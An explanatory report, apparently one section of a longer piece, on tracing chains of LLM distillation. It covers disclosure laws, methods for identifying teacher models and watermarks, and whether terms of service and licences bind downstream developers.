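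*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that confirming compliance with a base model's licence means verifying which models descend from it, including grandchildren and later generations. The chain continues into software that uses the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found 136,375 entries for code repositories that use 6,999 of Hugging Face's more popular models.

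### What Thinking Machines disclosed about Inkling

Thinking Machines names Kimi K2.5 in Inkling's launch post but not in its model card. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, which has nine short items, and NVIDIA's hosting page, *thinkingmachines inkling*, also describe the training data.

| Document | What it contains about synthetic data |
|---|---|
| Launch post | Data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5" |
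| Inkling's model card | Some data was "synthetically generated or augmented" |
| Training Data Documentation | The company "generates and uses synthetic data" |
| Nvidia's hosting page | "Synthetic", as one of three ways of collecting data |

The training-data page does not contradict the launch post. It covers the company's general practices and is "not specific to any single model", so it wouldn't necessarily list Inkling's teachers. But it calls synthetic data "internally generated", which a reader could easily take to mean that the company's own models wrote it. The phrase is literally true if Thinking Machines ran Kimi K2.5 on its own computers.

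The day after Inkling's launch, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that its model card was much shorter than he expected from American labs and that its training-data page contained almost nothing of interest. The page seems to have been written to meet a legal requirement.

### What disclosure laws ask about synthetic data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve items, and the nine headings on the Thinking Machines page follow them in the same order, with some combined, which suggests the company wrote the page to comply. Under the last item, developers must say whether they used synthetic data generation, and they may add what the data was for. They don't have to name the model that generated it, so one sentence is enough to comply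 with this item.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. In its section on synthetic data, a provider has to disclose whether it created AI-generated data for training, or had someone create it, and name the general-purpose models on the market that it used. Open-weight developers are not exempt. A summary for Inkling should therefore name Kimi K2.5 and any other such teacher models that the launch post leaves unnamed by saying "including".

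The European rules still leave several gaps in a chain:

- The template asks for the model that generated the data, not for that model's own teachers. Cedar would name Birch, and the reader would have to look for Alder in Birch's summary.
- A developer who downloads a published file of another model's answers may report it as a public dataset, and the template requires names only for the large ones.
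- A model that only rates or filters data, as Llama did for SmolLM3, probably falls outside the section on synthetic data.
- Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so Cedar could fine-tune Birch's model and owe no summary.
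- Models on the market before August 2025, including the original DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law covers more downstream developers because it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, for instance by fine-tuning it. Cedar would probably have to publish a summary there, but could leave out Birch's name. Neither law requires anyone to publish the whole chain. Both also depend on developers answering honestly, and to do that Birch would have to admit publicly that it broke Alder's terms.

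### The odds of seeing a whole chain

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly small gaps add up. Let $p$ be the probability that a developer names its model's teacher, and assume that each developer decides independently. An outsider can then follow a chain of $n$ steps back to the closed model with probability

$$P = p^n$$

Suppose a fourth firm, Dogwood, distills Cedar's model, so the chain has three steps. If Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each independently name their teacher with probability 0.5, the whole chain is visible with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%.

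| Chance that each developer names its teacher | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 72.9% | 59.0% |

An investigator who traces Dogwood's model backwards has to stop at the first developer who doesn't disclose a source. If each developer independently has a 50% chance of disclosing, the investigator recovers on average $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875$ steps out of three.

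In practice, the probabilities of disclosure differ. Cedar and Dogwood have little reason to hide their teachers if those models came with permissive licences, so suppose each names its teacher 90% of the time. Birch has broken Alder's terms, so suppose it names Alder only 5% of the time. The chance of seeing the whole chain is then $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 4%. If Cedar and Dogwood always disclosed, the chance would rise only to 5%. Better model cards downstream would help people find the intermediary, but would do little to help them identify the closed model it learned from.

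Outside evidence, such as a provider's accusation, can sometimes supply the missing information. Without an accusation or an admission, investigators have to look for signs of the teacher model in the student's behaviour.

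## Can a model's teachers be identified from its behaviour?

A model that learns from another model's text picks up habits of wording along with skills. An investigator can look for those habits in the finished model without its developer's help. The developer of a closed model can also plant a mark in that model's answers and later look for it in other companies' models. Researchers have made both methods work when one model learned directly from another. Tracing a teacher through an intermediate model is harder, and there is much less evidence about it.

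### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Checking which possible teacher's answers a model assigns the highest probability to is a poor way to identify its teacher, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues, who trained the small students in the thousand-example experiments, tried this test on the 19 students that had improved. It picked the right teacher for two of them, fewer than guessing among the four candidates would get on average.

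Their own method adds a reference model, usually an earlier version of the suspect from before the suspected distillation. It measures how much more probable each teacher's text has become since then. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, had already treated the identification of image models' teachers as a multiple-choice question, and Rawat and colleagues do the same for language models:

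1. The investigator picks about 200 public questions. These are proxy prompts, which stand in for the unknown questions that the suspect's developer used.
2. Every candidate teacher answers every question, and the investigator cuts the answers off at 2,048 tokens.
3. The investigator runs each answer through the suspect and the reference model, and records how probable each model finds it.
4. The candidate whose answers gained the most probability is the likeliest teacher.

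The score for candidate $T_k$ on question $x_i$ is

$$f(T_k(x_i), S) = -\left(\ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $S$ is the suspect, $R$ is the reference model and $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's answer. The loss $\ell_M(x,y)$ is the average negative log-probability that model $M$ assigns to the tokens of $y$. A low loss means that, on average, the model assigns those tokens high probability.

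Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.35 on Llama's answers and 0.50 on R1's, while the reference model's losses are 0.40 and 0.80. R1 is the better guess for the teacher, because the suspect's loss is 0.30 lower than the reference model's on R1's answers but only 0.05 lower on Llama's. The suspect's losses alone would have suggested Llama.

The investigator needs probabilities from the suspect and the reference model, so the method suits open-weight models. The investigator needs only text from the candidate teachers, so these can include closed models.

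Rawat and colleagues use different significance tests depending on whether they know the teacher. If they do, they count the questions on which it scores highest and compare the count with chance, which is one in $K$ for $K$ candidates. The smallest p-value for their own student models is $3.9\times10^{-121}$, or $(1/4)^{200}$, the probability that one of four candidates would score highest on all 200 questions if each were equally likely to do so on every question. This rules out luck, but it isn't the probability that an accusation is wrong, because some other candidate will still come first if the real teacher is missing from the list.

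If the teacher is unknown, the test uses the margin, the difference between the two highest average scores. The margin must exceed a threshold by a statistically significant amount on two separate sets of questions, with the same candidate first on both. The p-value is multiplied by $K-1$ because the leading candidate is chosen after seeing the scores.

### How often it finds the teacher

The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students. It also ranked R1 first among ten candidates, including Claude, o1 and o3, for seven models that other people had trained on R1's output. Six were DeepSeek's own distilled models and the seventh was s1.1-32B. Rawat and colleagues did not know how DeepSeek had prompted R1 or filtered its answers.

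A teacher can be identified even when the student has trained on very little of its output. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, the correct teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples, whichever of the three teachers had written them. The questions used to identify the teacher need not match the training data, since programming questions also worked for students trained on mathematical answers.

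The method needs a suitable reference model. For Llama students taught by GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the reference was a version of Llama without instruction training. Teachers are also harder to identify when they are told to change their usual writing style. When Llama-3.3-70B was given such instructions, the method found the teacher for only half of the students. This rose to three out of four when each candidate teacher was first shown a few samples of the student's writing.

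It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher. Rawat and colleagues tested this by removing the real teacher from the list in half of the trials, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| How they set the threshold | What they tested it on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| On the 19 students | The same 19 students | 85.5% |
| On the 19 students | The seven real models | 53.6% |
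| Without one type of student | That type of student | 82.9% |
| Without one teacher | That teacher's students | 60.5% |
| On six of the real models | The seventh | 92.9% |

The margin depends mostly on the teacher. Teachers that write out their reasoning leave a large margin, while Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't, leaves a small one, so a threshold that suits one teacher is wrong for another. All seven models behind the 92.9% figure had the same teacher, so an investigator with a new suspected teacher is closer to the 60.5% case.

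The significance test is stricter than the threshold alone. It detected 13 of the 19 students. But when the threshold was set using other teachers and the real teacher was not on the list, it wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19. At those rates, if an investigator tested 100 models, 20 taught by a candidate on the list and 80 by a teacher missing from it, the test would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 21. The rates come from only three teachers, so the real figures could be much better or worse.

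A teacher is also harder to identify when its reasoning is hidden. When Rawat and colleagues compared the R1-taught models with R1's final answers alone, without its reasoning traces, they identified R1 as the teacher of none of them. Outsiders face this problem with most closed reasoning models. Final answers can still reveal a teacher, since the method identified Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote no separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students. The difficulty arises when the student learned from long traces that the investigator can't see. A closed model's developer has the full traces, so it could run a better test than anyone else.

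### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose teachers are unknown, and describe the results as preliminary.

The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preview version makes a good reference model because it came out in November 2024, before R1's release in January 2025. The final version followed in March. It assigned more probability to R1's answers than the preview did, and the increase was far larger than for any other candidate's answers, so Alibaba may have trained QwQ on R1's answers. R1's permissive licence would have allowed this.

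For R1 itself, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller DeepSeek model, and o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. A second test relied on unusual characters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use many symbols outside ASCII, the basic set of letters, digits and punctuation. Rawat and colleagues replaced each such symbol in o1's answers with a plain code and measured how much the score worsened. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's output, at most 0.037 for models with no expected link to o1, and 0.937 for R1.

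That is about thirteen times the gap of any student known to have learned from o1, which is a reason for caution. R1 may have been trained on a great deal of o1's text, but the old reference model could also have inflated the number. GPT-OSS-120B's gap, for example, was 0.32 against its smaller sibling and 0.83 against GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. DeepSeek denies using reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and the result isn't strong enough to refute that.

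GPT-OSS is the hardest case because OpenAI has published no suitable earlier version. Measured against GPT-2 XL, R1 and the QwQ preview scored highest. At least three histories would fit:

- OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on R1's output.
- OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on output from its own o1, and R1 had also learned from o1. GPT-OSS and R1 would then resemble each other without either having taught the other.
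- GPT-OSS and R1 both learned from o1-like text on the web.

The score measures how much two models resemble each other, so it can't show which one learned from the other. Including o1 on the list didn't settle the question, because OpenAI shows customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, and o1 scores lower than it should without the full traces. OpenAI could probably answer the question, since it has o1's traces and presumably the earlier versions of GPT-OSS.

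One of the six researchers, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, which helped to fund the project. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models, so it has an interest in the finding about R1. The finding about GPT-OSS is less welcome to OpenAI, though, and the experiments with known teachers don't depend on either finding. The code is public.

Rawat and colleagues tested only students that had a single teacher and were distilled in their last stage of training. They did not test several distillations in a row. They also leave open whether, when one model writes the training data and another rewrites it, the method would identify the writer, the rewriter, a mixture or neither.

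### After someone else has trained the model further

Developers often fine-tune a distilled model again before releasing a product. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested twelve such models, which various groups had built on two of DeepSeek's small R1-distilled Qwen models. For ten of the twelve, the later training used rewards or self-play and no further R1 answers. These are real two-step chains, although the second step passed on weights and not just text.

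On mathematics questions, the method of Rawat and colleagues ranked R1 first for all twelve suspect models when the reference was the original Qwen, but for only three when it was DeepSeek's distilled model. The suspects and the distilled model had both learned from R1, so most of R1's influence cancelled out. The method also did poorly on general conversation. Even with the original Qwen as the reference, it was right for none of the twelve on one set of questions and four on another.

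Jang and colleagues built a method that needs no reference model and no probabilities. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the answer is" becomes determiner, noun, verb, and counts sequences of three to five such tags. Each candidate teacher gets a profile of its typical sequences. The suspect's score against candidate $T_k$ is

$$Z_k = \frac{d_k - m_k}{s_k}$$

where $d_k$ is the average distance between the suspect's answers and the candidate's profile. The average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile is $m_k$, and $s_k$ is the spread of those distances. A low score means that the suspect is closer to the candidate than the other models are. Without this correction, a candidate with a very ordinary style would look like everyone's teacher.

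This method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on all four sets of questions, and did not identify it as the teacher of the two original Qwen models. In a separate test on 19 new students of known teachers, it detected the teacher of 18 on mathematics and 15 on conversation. It made no false identifications when the real teacher was missing from the list of candidates. The reference-based method made up to ten false identifications on mathematics in the same experiment.

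The twelve models all descend from one teacher and two distilled models, so the perfect score may not hold for other models. Jang and colleagues also report that exact identification drops sharply when the list contains close relatives of the real teacher, and that enough fine-tuning on other text can hide an earlier teacher completely. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a developer never used a model's output.

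Identifying a teacher's model family may be more realistic than identifying its particular version. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributed two students of a GPT model to the GPT family, although one started from Qwen and the other from Llama. For commercial models with undisclosed teachers, the same method can show only which family they resemble most.

### Marks that pass into the student

A watermark is a statistical signal that a closed developer adds to its model's text, and it should not appear in the output of models that did not learn from that text. In the usual scheme, the developer's software uses the last few tokens and a secret key to pick a "green list", for example a random quarter of the vocabulary. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before choosing the next token. The list changes with the context, so readers don't notice the bias. Someone with the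 key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens and finding more than chance would produce.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that such a mark can pass into a student. They fine-tuned an older Llama model on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers written by a Llama 2 model, varying the share of watermarked pairs between runs. They then fed new watermarked text through the student and checked whether the student favoured green tokens at each position.

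With the student's weights, Sander and colleagues detected the watermark at a p-value below $10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the training data carried it. With only the student's text, they needed about 10%. These figures apply when the tester doesn't know which answers the student saw; when the tester does, 1% was enough in both cases. The 1% result is relevant to a company such as Anthropic, which has logs of the answers it gave to suspicious accounts. Even without a watermark, Sander and colleagues could show that a student had trained on particular answers if they had those answers and the student's weights. Anthropic's February post, which relies on account data, reports no such test on the accused companies' open models.

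A watermark test can give false positives if it counts the same sequence of tokens more than once, because chance patterns add up. Before Sander and colleagues removed such repeats, their test gave p-values below $10^{-30}$ on text from a student model that had never seen watermarked data.

A strong watermark spoils the answers, though, and a weak one may not survive training. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to get more of the mark into the student for the same loss of quality. They use a second model, the proxy, to estimate which tokens a student would learn most readily, and change the score of token $t$ in proportion to

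$$\Delta_t = q_t\left(\mathbb{1}[t \in G] - L\right), \qquad L = \sum_{j \in G} q_j$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the proxy gives the token, $G$ is the green list, $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[t\in G]$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne had probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If Canberra and Melbourne are green, the ordinary scheme raises both by the same amount. Under the new scheme, the changes are proportional to +0.101 for Canberra, −0.103 for Sydney and +0.002 for Melbourne, so the unlikely wrong answer gains almost nothing. On school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate under both schemes, the p-value for the student fell from 0.09 to 0.01. That is an improvement, but a test at 0.01 would still flag one innocent model in a hundred.

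Another approach gives the teacher a recognisable habit instead of marking its choice of words. In *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026), a hidden instruction makes the teacher end its answers with a follow-up question. A small Qwen student trained on these answers ended 450 of 452 replies with a question mark, compared with 23 of 452 for a student trained on ordinary answers. In the main experiment, which used a Llama teacher and 63 students, those built on Google's Gemma asked follow-up questions at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, those on Ai2's OLMo at 80.9%, and those on Qwen at 45.2%.

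Rewording the users' questions before sending them to the teacher weakened the habit but did not reliably remove it. Yang and colleagues did not test rewriting the teacher's answers, and a distiller who noticed the closing questions could delete them. Many chatbots also ask follow-up questions, so the habit alone is weaker evidence than a secret key.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark in the weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The researchers trained three secret experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through a private copy of the model, sees where the secret experts would have been active, and counts the green tokens that follow.

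At a threshold that flags about 1% of unmarked texts, the test detected 92.5% of marked ones. A Llama student, which has no experts, was then trained on 40,000 passages from a marked model. Depending on the teacher, the test detected 79.2% or 81.1% of the student's texts, and flagged 1.4% or 1.3% of texts from students of an unmarked model. The mark was designed for detecting stolen weights, but it could also help an open-weight developer find out who has trained on its model's outputs. The owner would have to keep the unmarked original private, because anyone with both versions could find the altered experts by comparing them.

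Paraphrasing the marked model's text before publication cut detection to between 34.9% and 57.0%. Distillers can also attack a mark during training. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that two methods thoroughly eliminated inherited watermarks. One paraphrases the training data to target the watermark. The other neutralises the mark when the student generates text, and keeps the benefit of distillation with little extra computation. The researchers don't claim the same for ordinary paraphrasing. One of them worked at Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, one of the companies the US agencies accuse of distillation.

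### How fast a mark fades

Even if nobody attacks it, a watermark gets weaker at each step, because each student learns it imperfectly and mixes in other data. The statistics from the fingerprinting paper make it possible to calculate the cost. Let $\gamma$ be the share of green tokens expected from a model that never saw the watermark, and $g$ the share measured over $n$ different contexts. Xu and colleagues give the p-value as at most

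$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

The difference $e = g-\gamma$ is the excess. Solving for $n$ gives the number of tokens needed to reach a chosen p-value:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{2e^2}$$

If a student keeps only a fraction $r$ of its teacher's excess, $e$ becomes $re$ and $n$ grows by a factor of $1/r^2$. Identifying the teacher takes four times as much text if the student keeps half of the excess, and a hundred times as much if it keeps a tenth. After two distillation steps with the same $r$, the factor is $1/r^4$.

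In the earlier example of invented firms, Birch distills Alder's closed model, Cedar distills Birch's, and Dogwood distills Cedar's. Suppose 25% of tokens would be green by chance and 65% are green in Alder's watermarked answers, an excess of 40 percentage points. The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed for a p-value of one in a million.

| Share of the excess kept at each step | Alder's answers | Birch's model | Cedar's model | Dogwood's model |
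|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 173 | 691 | 2,760 |
| 20% | 43 | 1,080 | 27,000 | 675,000 |
| 10% | 43 | 4,320 | 432,000 | 43 million |

Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens when they had the student's weights and 600,000 when they had only its text, so testing Cedar's model is feasible in every row. Testing Dogwood's model is impractical in the last row if Alder can use only its API. The excess in that row is 0.04 percentage points, and a small flaw in the test could produce an excess that size by itself.

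The value of $r$ is unknown for a chain of distillations, but an experiment by Sander and colleagues gives a rough figure for further fine-tuning of the same weights. They trained a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it again on human-written text. The base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −15 to −8. By the formula, this logarithm is proportional to the square of the excess, so about $\sqrt{8/15}$, or 73%, of the excess survived. Alder would need nearly twice as much text to be equally sure. If Cedar fine-tunes Birch's weights, the mark may mostly survive. If Cedar uses Birch's model only as a teacher, more of the mark will probably disappear. If Birch has used one of the removal methods that Pan and colleagues describe, Alder won't be able to detect the mark with any amount of text.

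### Direct or second-hand?

If Alder finds its watermark in Cedar's model, Cedar might have queried Alder's model, learned from Birch's, or trained on a published file of Alder's answers, since all three leave the same mark.

In the experiment on R1's descendants, only two of the twelve models had been trained on new R1 answers after DeepSeek's distillation. Jang and colleagues' method identified R1 as a teacher of all twelve. That was correct, because R1 had taught the models they came from, but it didn't show which developers had used R1's answers themselves.

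The strength of the signal doesn't settle the matter either. A faint watermark in Cedar's model could mean that Cedar trained on a few of Alder's answers or on many of Birch's. Several other kinds of evidence might help:

- **A second reference model.** If Cedar fine-tuned Birch's weights, an investigator can compare Cedar's model first with the version from before Birch's distillation and then with Birch's release. A sign of Alder in the first comparison but not the second suggests that Cedar added nothing from Alder itself. The second comparison is unreliable, however. On mathematics questions, it pointed to R1 for three of the twelve descendants, although only two had seen more of R1's answers.
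- **Different keys for different customers.** If Alder marks each account's answers with its own key, the key in Cedar's model shows who bought them. Birch's key would suggest that Cedar's model learned from Birch's, although Cedar could also have obtained Birch's data.
- **Marks that Birch's model lacks.** Cedar can't learn anything about Alder's model from Birch's that Birch's doesn't contain. If Alder's mark shows up in Cedar's answers on tax law, but Birch's model has no trace of it on that subject, Cedar must have had another source.

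The last kind of evidence can show that Birch's model wasn't Cedar's only source, but it can't show that Cedar never queried Alder directly, even if every mark in Cedar's model also appears in Birch's. Whether Cedar queried Alder affects what Cedar knew, which matters in trade-secret law, and the model's behaviour alone will seldom settle the question.

### When a model calls itself Claude

Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude is weak evidence that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model. When asked its name, a language model produces a likely continuation of the conversation rather than looking up a record of its origins. If it was trained on enough text in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, "Claude" becomes a likely answer, wherever the developer got that text.

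A simple calculation shows how much the evidence is worth. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a developer did or didn't distill Claude directly. Suppose also that a model would sometimes call itself Claude in 60% of cases if the developer did, and in 30% if it didn't, because of public transcripts, shared datasets or an intermediary. Hearing the model call itself Claude then raises the probability of direct distillation from 50% to

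$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.3} \approx 67\%$$

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to real cases. The more Claude text there is in public, the closer the two percentages are and the weaker the evidence is.

A correct name is even weaker evidence, because a developer can delete every training example that contains "I am Claude" or add examples with the right name. Other telltale phrases are also inconclusive. Rawat and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers to mathematics questions, but many people and other models write that too. Llama-3.3-70B put numbered step headings in all 200 of the answers they checked. Those headings are more distinctive, but a different prompt can suppress them.

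If Cedar's model calls itself Claude, it may have picked up the name from Birch's weights or Birch's answers, and Cedar may never have dealt with Anthropic. Cedar can check by asking Birch's model the same questions. If Birch's model uses the name about as often, Cedar's model probably inherited it. If Birch's model never uses it, Cedar should look through its own training data.

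## Do terms of service and licences bind anyone after the first step?

Whether Alder's ban binds Cedar under contract law depends heavily on whether Cedar ever queried Alder's model. The ban works as a promise to Alder, and a developer who only downloads Birch's model has usually made no such promise. A model's behaviour seldom shows whether Cedar queried Alder's model.

### What closed developers forbid

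The bans differ in wording:

- Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may not "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain the same ban for companies, which must not permit their own end users to do it either. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows a "Permitted Exception".
- Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, forbid customers to access its services "to train competing AI models" or to support anyone else's attempt. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, repeat the ban on training.
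- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".
- Microsoft's Copilot terms are the broadest. They forbid using the service or its data to improve any other AI service "directly or indirectly", according to Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a law review article by a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford.

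The word "indirectly" in Microsoft's terms seems written for chains of models, but it applies only to people who have agreed to those terms. OpenAI describes its terms as an agreement "between you and OpenAI OpCo, LLC", and Anthropic uses similar words.

A company can easily become bound by a website's terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, most US courts enforce them if users had reasonable notice. Courts are more likely to enforce terms that users must click to accept than terms behind an inconspicuous link. If Alder requires acceptance before it opens an account, as Anthropic does for Claude, it has a contract with Birch. Using false names on the accounts makes Birch harder to find but probably doesn't free it from the contract.

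Birch may have gone through a reseller instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic say distillers do. In that case the reseller accepted Alder's terms, and Birch may have accepted only the reseller's. Alder could argue that the reseller acted as Birch's agent, but it would need evidence of their arrangement.

Henderson and Lemley doubted that someone who runs queries for a distiller would breach the usual terms. Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party's attempt seems to cover that case. The ban gives Anthropic a claim against the reseller, which may be a small company with little money and no copy of the finished model.

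### Why the ban stops at the account

Contracts bind only the people who make them, unlike property rights, which bind everyone. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to a particular object or copy of a program against whoever receives it next. But a closed model's answer is plain text with no terms attached. Attaching terms would be awkward, because customers put these answers into emails, reports and web pages, and every reader would have to receive a licence too.

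The ChatGPT conversations used to train the open model Vicuna were on the web, where anyone could read them without an account. In 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had breached Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting public posts, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in.

Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues on similar grounds that a user can publish ChatGPT's answers under an open licence and that OpenAI's restrictions don't pass to people who receive the data. This is probably right for strangers who download the answers, but the person who generated them is still bound, because licensing the answers to others doesn't cancel that person's own promise to OpenAI.

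Cedar may still have an account with Alder for other reasons. Most software companies have used ChatGPT or Claude, so many downstream developers have accepted the terms. They would then be in breach only if the ban covers what they did.

OpenAI defines "Output" as what a user receives in response to that user's own input. Read literally, this excludes both the answers that Birch's model gives Cedar and the answers Cedar finds online that OpenAI gave to another customer. A court might read it more broadly, but the definition favours Cedar.

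Cedar could also breach Anthropic's terms if its engineers use Claude to write the training code for a competing model, because that may count as accessing the service to build a competitor. The risk would exist even if Birch's model had never learned anything from Claude.

### Can Birch license more than it has?

Birch's MIT licence gives Cedar permission to use whatever rights Birch holds in the model, but it doesn't cover rights that belong to Alder. This limit usually matters little to Cedar, because it has an effect only if Alder has a right that extends to the weights themselves.

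Alder's terms of service are a contract, so they bind only the people who agreed to them. If a customer breaks them by training a model on Alder's outputs, Alder can sue that customer, but the contract gives it no claim against people who later use the model. Alder might also have a claim against those later users if copyright or trade-secret law gives it rights in what was copied. Such a claim would be harder for a developer like OpenAI, which assigns to its users whatever rights it has in their output.

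Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for developers, takes a harsher view, warning that people who download an open-weight model "inherit" the licence violations of whoever trained it. In its example, a start-up builds on a model that someone fine-tuned on Llama 3's output in breach of Meta's licence.

This goes too far as a claim about contracts, because the start-up didn't break Meta's terms if it never accepted them and never used Llama. Legal Layer's stronger argument is that under trade secret law, a recipient who had reason to know of wrongdoing can be liable without any contract. But it concedes that this is very hard to prove against someone who trained on a publicly available dataset.

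If Alder turned out to hold such a right, Cedar could expect little help from Birch. The standard MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both disclaim any warranty that the material doesn't infringe others' rights. Legal Layer suggests that buyers ask for a written promise that the developer broke no third party's terms, plus compensation if that proves false. A company that pays Birch for a commercial licence can try to negotiate this, unlike someone who downloads a free file, but the promise's value depends on whether Birch is honest and able to pay.

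### What open-model licences pass on

Birch's licence is the only document that almost certainly applies to Cedar. Open-model licences differ in how much they require of people who build on the weights, and in whether they impose any conditions on people who train on the output.

| Model | If Cedar distributes a model built on the weights | If Cedar trains a separate model on the output |
|---|---|---|
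| DeepSeek-R1 (MIT) | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Nothing; DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 (modified MIT) | Keep the notice; very large commercial products must also display the Kimi name | Nothing stated |
| Inkling (Apache 2.0) | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | Nothing stated |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Pass on Meta's licence | Forbidden, unless the result is itself a Llama derivative |
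| Llama 3.1 and later | Pass on Meta's licence; begin the new model's name with "Llama" | Begin the new model's name with "Llama" |
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Pass on Google's terms, including its use restrictions | The same, if the new model is meant to perform like Gemma |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | Nothing stated |

The MIT and Apache licences ask little of later users, who only have to keep the notices and licence text with each copy they pass on. Moonshot's addition to the MIT licence is a display requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It covers the software and works derived from it, so it could apply to a company that fine-tunes Kimi's weights. It probably doesn't apply to Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5's output but not its weights, so Moonshot's licence probably left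 the company free to release Inkling under Apache 2.0.

Meta's Llama licence requires developers to start a model's name with "Llama" if they built the model from Llama's weights or trained it on Llama's output, but they don't always comply. DeepSeek, for example, named the largest of its R1-distilled models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

The old Gemma terms went furthest. A "Model Derivative" included any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output, even through synthetic data. The output itself did not count. Legal Layer infers that if someone publishes Gemma's answers under a Creative Commons licence and a stranger distills a model from them, Google's terms immediately apply to the stranger's model.

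That inference is wrong because Google's definition of a derivative, however broad, binds only those who have accepted its terms. Google has a claim if Cedar downloads Gemma itself, accepts the terms and distills it, but Cedar has accepted no such terms if it finds only the Creative Commons file.

Flow-down terms also fail when one person leaves them out, as can happen with the Gemma derivatives tagged MIT or Apache. Google could pursue the uploader for dropping its terms. Meta requires people to click to accept a licence before downloading Llama from its official page, but it too had trouble controlling copies. Henderson and Lemley report that it sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting the original Llama, and gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

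An open-source licence normally works because copyright forbids copying without permission. Someone who breaks the licence's conditions loses that permission and becomes an infringer, even if they never signed anything. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, as Henderson and Lemley think likely, copying them needs no permission, and the licensor has only an ordinary contract claim against whoever accepted the terms.

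### A share-alike duty for distilled models

Some people want licences to keep distilled models open. A share-alike term, also called copyleft, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to use the same licence. Such terms have long been common in software, where the derivative contains some of the original code, but a distilled model contains none of its teacher's parameters.

*Distillation and OSS Licensing* is a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source. It considers a draft licence that would extend the duty to such models. Under the draft, a model is a derivative if the user develops it from the original's weights, activations or output to achieve similar behaviour. The draft allows distillation but applies the licence's conditions to the resulting model.

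Participants disagreed about whether such a licence could count as open source. The Open Source Definition bars licences from discriminating against fields of use (point 6) and from restricting other software (point 9). One participant compared the clause to that of a graphics program whose licence sets conditions on every picture people draw with it, which the community would not accept.

The reply was that the clause leaves ordinary answers free, and the duty applies only to a new model that depends on the licensed one, made by someone who agreed to the condition when downloading it. Another participant thought point 6 was probably satisfied but point 9 was unclear. The comparison with the graphics program seems too broad, since nobody draws a picture to replace the drawing program. Still, a distilled model is separate software, which point 9 protects.

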